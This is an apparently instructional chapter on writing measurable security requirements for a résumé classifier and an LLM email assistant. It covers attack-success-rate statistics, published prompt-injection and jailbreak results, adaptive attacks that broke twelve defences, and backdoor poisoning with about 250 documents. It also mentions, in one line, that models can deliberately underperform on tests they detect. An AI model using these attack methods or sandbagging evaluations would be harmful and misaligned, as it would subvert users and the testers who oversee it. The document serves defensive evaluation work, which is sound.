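The employer cares most about evasion, so that requirement needs the most detail. It could read like this, with X and Y for the values that the employer still has to decide:

| Part | Résumés edited to reach the shortlist |
|---|---|
| Applies to | The classifier, the program that extracts text from uploaded files, and the score needed for the shortlist |
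| Metric | Of the test résumés that miss the shortlist unedited, the share that reach it after one permitted edit |
| Attacker | One capable person with several weeks and $10,000, who knows how the system works and can practise on a copy but can't read the weights or scores |
| Permitted edits | Hidden text, rewording, a new order of sections, phrases from the job advertisement; no new qualifications |
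| Dataset | A random sample of last year's applications that the developer kept out of training, from every type of job the employer fills |
| Method | Adaptive attacks by someone who didn't build the classifier; the report lists failed attempts too |
| Threshold | At most X per cent for the most effective single trick; the rate with a tailored edit for each résumé also goes in the report |
| Ordinary performance | On unedited résumés, the classifier agrees with experienced recruiters at least Y per cent of the time |
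| Basis for X | Tolerable undeserved interviews a year ÷ expected attempts a year, with the evidence for both |

With the employer's earlier estimates, X would be 5. Including the text extractor in the test matters because an extractor that discards invisible text would defeat one of the most common tricks without any change to the model, and a test of the model alone would miss that.

The other attacks can have shorter entries:

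| Attack | Metric | Attacker | Data | Value to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | A member of staff who can see scores | Past applicants, some in the training data and some set aside at random | Highest true-positive rate |
| Extraction | Share of tricks developed on a copy that also work on the original | A coaching business that knows the outcome of 2,000 applications | Test résumés close to the cut-off | Highest share |
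| Poisoning | Rise in one group's shortlist rate after retraining | A recruiter who falsifies 50 of 1,000 interview results | Last year's interview results, with the false ones added | Largest rise |

The attacker in the membership entry is an insider because applicants never see their scores. If the employer later shows applicants their scores, the membership and extraction entries will both describe the wrong attacker, and the old results will no longer apply.

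## Measured requirements for generative models and agents

An attack on the résumé classifier succeeds when the edited résumé reaches the shortlist. A language model answers in free text, and an agent also takes actions, so testers have to define success before they can count it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and success means getting content that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, and success means the model does something its user didn't ask for, such as forwarding a file. A model that refuses every question about nerve gas may still forward the file, so a baseline needs a separate limit for each kind of attack.

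Both limits use the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. For the same model, this rate can vary more than a hundredfold depending on those conditions.

### What testers count

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Most count goals rather than attacks. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as instructions for building a phishing website. One study may count a goal as reached if any of many attempts works, while another allows only one attempt.

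One study compared two jailbreak methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for an older one. It collected 392 answers to each harmful request for its own method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, but took only one answer per request for the older method. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success each time, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98 per cent of the time. The reported gap therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

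Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak, putting 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods had reported success rates of 31 per cent for the same plain requests asked once and 88 per cent for the best jailbreak, but it used a different judge of success.

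Badly chosen requests can also distort the rate. The same evaluation included ten "harmful" requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven might, and answering the other two would be harmless. The test counts an answer to a harmless request as a successful attack, even though the model is working as intended.

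Testers often use another language model to judge success, and its mistakes affect the rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = (true rate × share of successes the judge recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it miscounts as successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time. A judge that is 80 per cent accurate on each could produce measured failure rates of 46 and 60 per cent if its mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between them. False alarms distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose the email assistant follows 0.27 per cent of hostile instructions, and the judge catches all of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless outcomes. The measured rate would be about 1.27 per cent, nearly five times the true rate.

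Injection tests can often avoid this problem, because a program can check whether the file left the mailbox. It is harder to decide whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon, so a jailbreak report should include the judge's error rates for each model, measured against human experts.

### Rates published in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Claude Opus 5 model. The card contains two kinds of injection test.

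One benchmark tests every model against the same stored attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, built it with government institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. A single attempt against Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. For Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, the rate with 15 attempts was 43.9 per cent. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards.

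If each attempt against Sol had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38 per cent of the time. The actual figure is lower, probably because some scenarios are much weaker than others and repeating attempts on a strong one adds little to the chance of success.

In the other kind of test, attackers change their methods in response to what the model does. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on:

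| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards for code and computer use are programs that inspect incoming text for injected instructions. For the browser, Anthropic combined such programs with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It calls this combination auto mode.

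Attackers succeeded in only 0.56 per cent of attempts, but they broke about a third of the coding scenarios at least once. A company whose product resembled one of those 13 would learn little from the average success rate. A requirement should therefore limit both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios that attackers break at least once.

Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests had advantages that real attackers usually lack, because they could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. That is a fair point about a criminal who sends one email to each of a thousand companies, but it is less reassuring for a company with a determined enemy, who could practise on a rented copy of the system.

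Older results show how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that attacks through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

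Gray Swan now also publishes its own results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose jailbreak tests include requests for help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it reported that the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a patient attacker would have a better chance than the one-attempt figures suggest.

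iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of cases. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are free to download, did worst at 94.3 per cent. A company that hosts such a model itself has to add its own safeguards. The models differ enough that a baseline can reasonably rule out the weakest.

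### Results that cannot be compared

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's in the tracker. But in the July system card, Opus 5 has a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts, which would have put it ahead of Argon, at 2.3 per cent. The results can both be correct if the attacks, settings or Claude versions differed. A buyer who ranked the models by combining these figures would get a ranking that neither test supports.

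Comparing even one developer's results can be misleading. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic later reported that 7.03 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in coding tests. The newer model may be weaker, or the attacker may have become stronger. The second explanation is plausible because Gray Swan's attack tool learns from earlier models. Only a test of both models against the same attacker could show which explanation is right.

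The largest gap concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the agent's auto mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time on a small sample. His web page led the agent through a series of reasonable steps to run his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful. A test that counts only obeyed instructions would miss this, so a requirement should define a successful attack by its outcome, such as an outsider's code running on the machine.

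For two results to be comparable, these conditions have to match:

| Condition | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Attack set | Where the attacks came from, and whether the developer trained the model on them |
| Attacker's knowledge | Which defences the attacker knew about, and whether they practised on this model, an older one or the test scenarios |
| Attempts | The number of tries per goal, and whether one success is enough |
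| Judge of success | Who or what decided, by what definition, and with what error rate on each model |
| Safeguards | Every filter, classifier and approval step that was switched on |
| Tools | What the agent could read and do, and in which setting |

The report should also state the model's exact version and settings. Extended reasoning, for example, lowered the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent in coding tests but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in the browser.

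*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a robustness score from OpenAI that seems to imply an attack success rate of about 2.9 per cent. That score is per attack, whereas Argon's similar figure of 2.3 per cent is a rate within 15 attacks, so the two measure different quantities. VentureBeat says the Opus 4.8 card separates results by setting and that other developers don't do this. A buyer may therefore have to ask a supplier for the missing test conditions before using its figure.

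### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Tests against stored attacks are also limited because a defence can stop every known attack and fail against the next one, as image researchers had already discovered. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested whether defences for language models had the same problem in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

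The researchers chose 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and matched each with attacks likely to work against it. Some attacks used the model's gradients, while others used a language model that improved its attempts through trial and reward, or a program that repeatedly varied texts and kept the most promising ones. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They reused each defence's original tests where possible and checked by hand that every success was real.

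| Type of defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks outside text as data, repeats the user's request, or adds a protective instruction | Above 95% for all three defences |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% to 100% for all three |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for attacks and blocks them | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
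| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test to see whether outside text has changed the model's behaviour | One defence failed every time; the other failed 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

Two of the prompting defences allowed as few as 1 per cent of the stored attacks to succeed on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents. One of the trained models allowed 2 per cent of them, but 96 per cent of adaptive attacks. An assessor who saw only the results for stored attacks would have approved all three.

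On selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants 100 per cent. The human figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so one person working alone might not always succeed. Still, a supplier that has used only automated attacks can't claim to have tested against the strongest attackers available.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, rather than how much effort that would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop opportunists, as the team acknowledges for filters. The results can't be used to rank the 12 defences, since the tests differed. But they give good reason to reject "blocks 99 per cent of known attacks" as evidence that a model meets a limit.

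### What has improved since

Developers have changed their testing methods. Anthropic cites the paper to explain why it uses adaptive tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play to find weaknesses before a model's wide release. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, scoring too well for the tests to reveal further progress. A baseline that names one public test could therefore become useless within a few model generations.

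Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more secure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and one small language model. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. At worst, attackers hijacked 19 tasks with the model trained on the larger collection and 11 with the other. The same pattern appeared in three of four such comparisons. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words, so a supplier's claim to have survived "thousands of attacks" may be very weak evidence of security.

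The PIPETTE system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the trained agent less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Attackers who rewrote their texts over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks. That is far below the 90 per cent or more that Nasr and colleagues often reached, but the models, attackers and tasks differed, so differences between the tests may explain part of the improvement.

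PIPETTE also preserved the agent's usefulness. The protected model finished 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. An agent behind PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues had broken, finished only 16.19 per cent of its tasks under one attack, because the filter discarded whole documents that the agent needed. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE in that test. A requirement that limited only successful attacks would therefore have favoured PromptGuard. The requirement should also set a minimum share of tasks completed, both with and without an attack.

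### Prompt injection may never be fully removed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that better training will end prompt injection. In its December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that training doesn't give a language model a true boundary between instructions and data, because the model only predicts the next piece of text. He therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

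Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

The title of that article suggests the opposite view, and the evidence for it is Anthropic's browser tests, in which professional attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. That is impressive, but they broke 11 without auto mode, so much of the protection came from software around the model. Rehberger got past auto mode in Claude Code. The browser result applies to one product and one set of attackers, and it can't show that no attack exists.

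People also disagree about how much a small remaining rate of successful attacks matters. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is not a security fix. He points out that databases would be unsafe if their defence against injected commands failed once in a hundred times (Willison, 2025). He is right about any system in which one successful attack can cause severe harm, but a product that only summarises public news can tolerate more failures. The acceptable rate depends on the harm injected text can cause, which designers can control more reliably than the model's behaviour.

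### Limiting what injected text can cause

Meta offers a simple rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, for example a person who approves its actions.

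Meta gives the example of an email assistant that, without restrictions, has all three properties, so a hostile email could make it send the contents of the inbox to an attacker. The designer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the message. Restricting recipients is the least disruptive option for the email company, and the gateway rule that limits messages to the company's own domain already does this.

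The rule has gaps, some of which Meta acknowledges. Users may approve messages without reading them. An agent with only two of the properties can still give its user false information. Meta publishes no measurements of how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it prevents, so a company that adopts it would have to measure both.

David C recommends a shorter principle, from an online discussion that included Willison, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant processing a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open the merger plans, because strangers can't read them. It could still write to the payroll department, as strangers can, but payroll trusts a message from the company's own assistant more, so the gateway could label any message the assistant wrote after reading outside mail.

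*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, from Google and ETH Zürich. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps. An email containing the instruction "forward the inbox" therefore can't add a step to the program. The other model reads outside text and extracts details such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each detail came from, and checks a policy before every action.

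CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Many companies would accept that loss in exchange for a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the flow of actions and data described in the policies, which someone has to write. A hostile email can still supply a false meeting time or mislead the model that summarises it. CaMeL also handles some useful requests poorly, such as "do what Anna's email asks", because the steps depend on text that the planning model is not allowed to see.

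Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) collected several simpler designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In one, the agent can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. In another, it commits to a plan before it opens any outside text. They analyzed the safety of several examples, including an email assistant, by reasoning and did not measure attacks. Microsoft's related system, FIDES, uses information-flow control (rules about where data from each source may go), according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

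An assessor can test part of the protection in these designs by replacing the language model with a simple program that requests every forbidden action, as a completely hijacked model might. If the gateway refuses every request, the restriction holds no matter how persuasive an attacker's text is. This check is as definite as the one for root login, but it covers only the actions the assessor thought to forbid.

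### Poisoning a large model

Attackers can use prompt injection against a model in use, but they can also poison its training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included documents meant to teach a backdoor. About 250 of these documents were enough to implant the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

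The main experiments used a fairly harmless backdoor, in which a particular phrase made the model produce gibberish. They don't establish that 250 documents would suffice for a model many times larger or for a more complicated backdoor. An attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters. But the result makes percentages a poor basis for a requirement, because a developer that tolerated one suspicious document in a million could still have 1,000 of them in a collection of a billion.

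Testers of a large model should plant a specified number of poisoned documents in its training data, rather than a specified share, and measure how often the trigger works. Few buyers can afford to train a large model, so a company that rents one has to ask the provider to run these tests on smaller models and to supply records of where the training data came from.

If the email company fine-tunes a model on its own mailboxes, a stranger could poison the training data by email. Sending 250 emails is easy, though the number needed for fine-tuning may differ. The company could exclude outside mail from the training data or cap the number of messages from any one sender. The gateway also helps, since it blocks a forbidden message whether a poisoned document or a hostile email caused the request.

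### Leaks of training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) reports the recovery of more than 10,000 distinct passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. The model rarely repeated its training data in normal use, but an unusual type of request made it do so far more often. Its ordinary behaviour was therefore a poor guide to the worst case, as is also true of defences that face adaptive attacks.

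A common test for memorization gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the exact text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) used this test and found that larger models repeat more training text, and that models are more likely to repeat passages that appear many times in the training data. Removing duplicates from the data is therefore a simple precaution. The test can miss a leak if the model changes a few words but still reveals the secret.

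A company that fine-tunes a model can plant invented secrets, such as random account numbers, in the training data and count how many its testers recover. The requirement might be that testers with 10,000 queries recover none of 1,000 numbers, each planted once. The company should also plant some numbers several times, because a real password may be repeated in a long chain of replies that quote it. It should keep a second set of numbers out of the data to measure how often a lucky guess counts as a recovery.

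This test doesn't apply to documents that an assistant looks up while it works. If the email assistant reveals a confidential message it has just opened, the cause may be a prompt injection or an excessive permission, and removing the message from the training data would not help. Some suppliers promise never to train on customers' data, but this addresses only leaks through the weights, not leaks of documents the assistant opens.

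### A specimen requirement for the email assistant

For prompt injection, the company can combine a restriction that an assessor checks with a rate that testers measure:

| Part | Hostile instructions in incoming mail |
|---|---|
| Applies to | The complete assistant: model version, system prompt, filters, gateway and tools |
| Design restriction | After reading outside mail, the assistant may write only to company addresses and may not open files marked confidential. The gateway labels its messages as based on outside mail. An employee can approve an exception for one exact message. |
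| Check of the restriction | In the gateway's trial mode, replace the model with a program that requests each forbidden action. The gateway must refuse every one. |
| Metric | The share of hostile emails after which the assistant takes a harmful action that the gateway allows |
| Attack set | New attacks by independent testers, including people, plus a stored set for comparing versions |
| Attacker | Ten professionals with three months who know the design and can practise on a copy, but can't read the weights |
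| Attempts | Each delivered email counts as one attempt. The report gives the rate for first attempts and the share of scenarios broken within 200. |
| Judge | A program compares the gateway's log with a list of harmful actions, and a person reviews every success and a sample of failures |
| Safeguards | The same as in daily use; a second result without the filters also goes in the report |
| Threshold | At most 2.7% of first attempts, and at most Y of the test scenarios within 200 attempts |
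| Usefulness | The assistant finishes at least Z% of ordinary tasks, with and without hostile mail in the inbox |
| Monitoring | Any refused request raises an alert |

The last entry is based on David C's observation that attackers usually need to refine their methods, so failed requests can reveal an attack early. Y depends on how much harm a targeted attack could do within the company, and Z depends on how much work the company expects from the assistant.

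The 2.7 per cent limit applies only while the gateway blocks the most damaging messages. If someone removed the recipient rule to make the assistant more convenient, the model would follow just as many hostile instructions, but one of them could send the merger plans to a competitor. The old limit of 0.27 per cent would apply again, and even an assistant that met it could leak the plans.

The restriction alone would leave the company's employees exposed. An assistant that obeyed every hostile email could send payroll a false request every day without breaking any gateway rule. The label might make the staff suspicious at first, but after several months of mostly genuine messages carrying it, some would stop noticing it.

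## Testing against the threshold and re-testing after changes

If testers send the email assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds, the measured attack success rate is zero. The true rate could still be above 0.27 per cent, the limit that applies when the gateway doesn't restrict recipients. An assistant that fails on one hostile email in 200 (0.5 per cent) would still have about a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300.

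### How many attempts are enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test, an assessor looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, because any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons to remember the same rule when they read of a zero complication rate among more than 30 patients.

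After 300 clean attempts the upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. These are the numbers of attempts needed for the limits in the two running examples, using unrounded values such as 1 in 365 for 0.27 per cent:

| System | Limit | Attempts if none may succeed | Attempts if one may succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé classifier, most effective single trick | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Email assistant with the recipient rule | 2.7% | 108 | 172 |
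| Email assistant without the recipient rule | 0.27% | 1,092 | 1,730 |
| The same, for one success in ten years | 0.027% | 10,933 | About 17,300 |

Good products often fail such tests. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, almost three times better than required, would pass a test that allows no successes in 1,092 attempts only about a third of the time. The same assistant would pass a test that allows one success in 1,730 attempts 48 per cent of the time, so a supplier that trusts its product has a reason to pay for the longer test.

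The assessor has to choose the test plan before testing starts. Suppose a supplier aims for 1,092 clean attempts, sees one attempt succeed, and continues to 1,730 hoping that no more do. An assistant exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. Testing many versions and reporting only the one that passed is worse. If 14 versions are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 per cent.

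The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative may give bad results in further calculations. If the company used 0.27 per cent to forecast its losses after a clean test, it would budget for one successful attack a year. The true rate might be far lower, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

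Public test sets are often too small for strict limits. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company's research lab, examines AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful responses to them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.57 per cent. This rules out a rate of 1 per cent, which takes 299 prompts, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But such benchmarks can't settle questions about very rare failures. For any failure rate below about 1.4 per 100,000 responses, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than one half as high.

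### From one attempt to many

A limit per attempt can sound stricter than it is. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a success rate of 0.27 per cent per attempt, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 24 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the company would need a rate of about 0.05 per cent, and its testers would need about 5,840 attempts without a success to show it.

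The formula can mislead when some scenarios are much weaker than others. A tester can avoid this by working from the recorded attempts on each scenario. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, calculates the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain at least one success. If 2 of 200 attempts on a scenario succeeded, 9.8 per cent of the possible groups of ten would contain a success. Averaging these shares over all scenarios gives a better estimate than putting one average rate into the formula.

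### When attempts are not independent

Attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 1,092 hostile emails consist of 14 scenarios, each reworded 78 times. If rewording never changes the outcome, the testers have only 14 independent observations, and the upper bound is 19 per cent instead of 0.27 per cent.

NIST's AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some test questions being harder than others. NIST tried them on the results of 22 language models, though on tests of ability rather than attacks. Another common method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the test results and records how much the success rate varies between them. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that poison an agent's memory, uses the bootstrap and explains that its intervals describe variability within the benchmark. They don't formally test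 whether one model is safer than another.

The bootstrap cannot measure uncertainty when a test records no failures. Every sample drawn from a list of zeros is also all zeros, so the method gives an interval from 0 to 0. *Cortex* warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty, so a supplier who reports "0 per cent, plus or minus 0" has used the wrong method.

Attackers who learn cause a more serious problem. The outside firm that tested Claude Code's auto mode failed in all 720 attempts. If those attempts had been independent samples of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate would almost certainly have been below 0.42 per cent. But that bound applies only to the firm's attacks, and Rehberger got through with a different one.

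#### Counting a whole campaign

*Cortex* treats an adaptive attack with several steps as one trial with its own fixed budget. This is the right way to count, but it makes statistical proof impractical. If the limit is that ten professionals with three months have at most a 5 per cent chance of making the assistant leak a confidential file, the zero-failure rule requires 59 such teams to try and fail, which is nearly 150 person-years of work. One team's failure would rule out only a chance of success above 95 per cent.

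Kaur's approach gets more evidence from one campaign by comparing how likely its result would be if the assistant were weak and if it were strong. Suppose a skilled team would break a weak assistant 90 per cent of the time and a strong one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the assistant is strong rather than weak are multiplied by nine. Now suppose a tester uses fixed prompts that elicit harm from a weak assistant once in 1,000 tries and from a strong one half as often. The tester would need about 4,400 tries without a harmful response to get as much evidence.

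Kaur made up the 90 and 10 per cent to illustrate the method. If a team breaks 90 per cent of both weak and strong assistants, the company learns nothing from the team's failure to break its assistant. The same is true of an incompetent team that breaks neither kind. The company can check its testers by also giving them a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant, without telling them which copy is which. If they can't break the weakened copy, their failure to break the real one is not evidence that it is secure.

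A test result should state the attacker, the effort and the date. For example, it might read, "By 30 April, ten testers who knew the design and had practised on a copy for three months had not made version 4.2 leak a confidential file." Readers can then compare that effort with the effort they expect from a real attacker. The percentage of test emails that succeed is still useful for assessing mass-mailed attacks, as long as the test emails resemble real attack emails.

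### What the report must record

The conditions that make two results comparable, such as the attack set and the safeguards, belong in every report. An assessor who has to decide whether a product passed also needs these entries:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Product | Exact version of the model and every filter, all settings, and the hash of each file the tester could read |
| Attack budget | Attempts per scenario, hours of work, and spending on computing |
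| Testers | Their experience with this kind of attack, who paid them, and whether they helped to build the product |
| Raw counts | Attempts and successes for each scenario, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped early |
| Plan | The threshold, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping, with the date on which someone fixed them |
| Dates | When testing began and ended, and when the result expires |

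Raw counts matter most, because an assessor can calculate every percentage and bound from them. Without them, "no successful attacks" could mean none in 20 attempts or none in 20,000.

Testers also need to check the method they use to decide whether an attack succeeded. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an attack tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that scoring programs that look for certain words flag roughly 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of harmless answers. If 0.27 per cent of attacks succeeded, more than 99 per cent of the answers flagged by such a program would be false alarms.

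A person who reviews every flagged answer can remove the false alarms but can't recover the successes that the judge missed. If the judge misses one in ten successes, the testers need 1,214 clean attempts instead of 1,092.

Official guidance covers only part of this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on running automated tests and reporting the results, and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. The best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-team testing and agents. Anyone who needs rules for a live attack on an agent will have to write most of them.

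### Stored attacks and live testers

A stored set of attacks takes little effort to run, and it tests every version of the product on the same emails. If more attacks succeed after an update, the update is the likely cause. But a published set becomes less useful over time. If it ends up in the training data, the model may learn to resist those particular prompts. Developers also deliberately train on known attacks. This is good practice, but a high score on those attacks is then weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

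An assessor can check whether publishing the attacks affected the results by keeping half of the set private. Suppose all 500 published attacks fail against a model, but 15 of 500 unpublished attacks of the same kind succeed. If publication had made no difference, the chance of all 15 successes being in the private half would be less than 1 in 30,000. Testing a rented model sends every private prompt to the provider, so the contract should forbid the provider from training on them.

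NIST has started a testing programme that uses data developers can't see in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will begin with large models that handle both images and text. Secret test data doesn't solve every problem, because models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, as Kaur notes. Test emails should therefore look like ordinary mail, and the assistant should have the same tools and mailboxes it has at work, but with invented messages.

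Live testers can find attacks that no stored set contains. Their results are harder to compare, since two teams will try different things, and the second may have read about the first team's work. The email company can run its stored set after every change and hire live testers less often. The company then adds each attack they find to the private part of the stored set.

### Changes that require a new test

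A re-test trigger is a change that invalidates earlier test results and requires new tests. An administrator can usually rerun a full server scan overnight, but a live attack on an assistant takes weeks, so the baseline has to specify which changes require which tests.

#### Fine-tuning

A model's resistance to attack depends on its weights, which fine-tuning changes, so new training examples can weaken that resistance even if they have nothing to do with security. Examples meant to improve resistance vary greatly in how well they work. In the experiment that Help Net Security reported, new attacks hijacked up to 19 of 40 tasks with one trained copy of a model and up to 11 with the other. Two suppliers could therefore both truthfully say that they had trained against prompt injection, yet sell products with very different levels of resistance.

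Privacy should also be re-tested after adversarial training, which made membership inference against Song and colleagues' classifier more accurate by about 19 percentage points.

#### Compression

Companies often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, usually by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits (16 possible patterns) instead of 16 bits (65,536). Rounding shifts most weights slightly, which can change the model's output on borderline inputs. Scores on ordinary quality tests may barely change, because these tests average over typical inputs, whereas attackers look for unusual ones. A dishonest supplier could in principle choose weights so that the model behaves safely until they are rounded. Testers should therefore attack the compressed model. Its file has its own hash, so an assessor can confirm that the company deployed the file that was tested.

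#### A provider's silent update

A provider can replace a rented model or change its settings without any action by the customer. Extended reasoning made Opus 4.8 harder to attack in coding tests but easier to attack in the browser, so turning on such a feature by default could make one customer's product safer and another's more dangerous.

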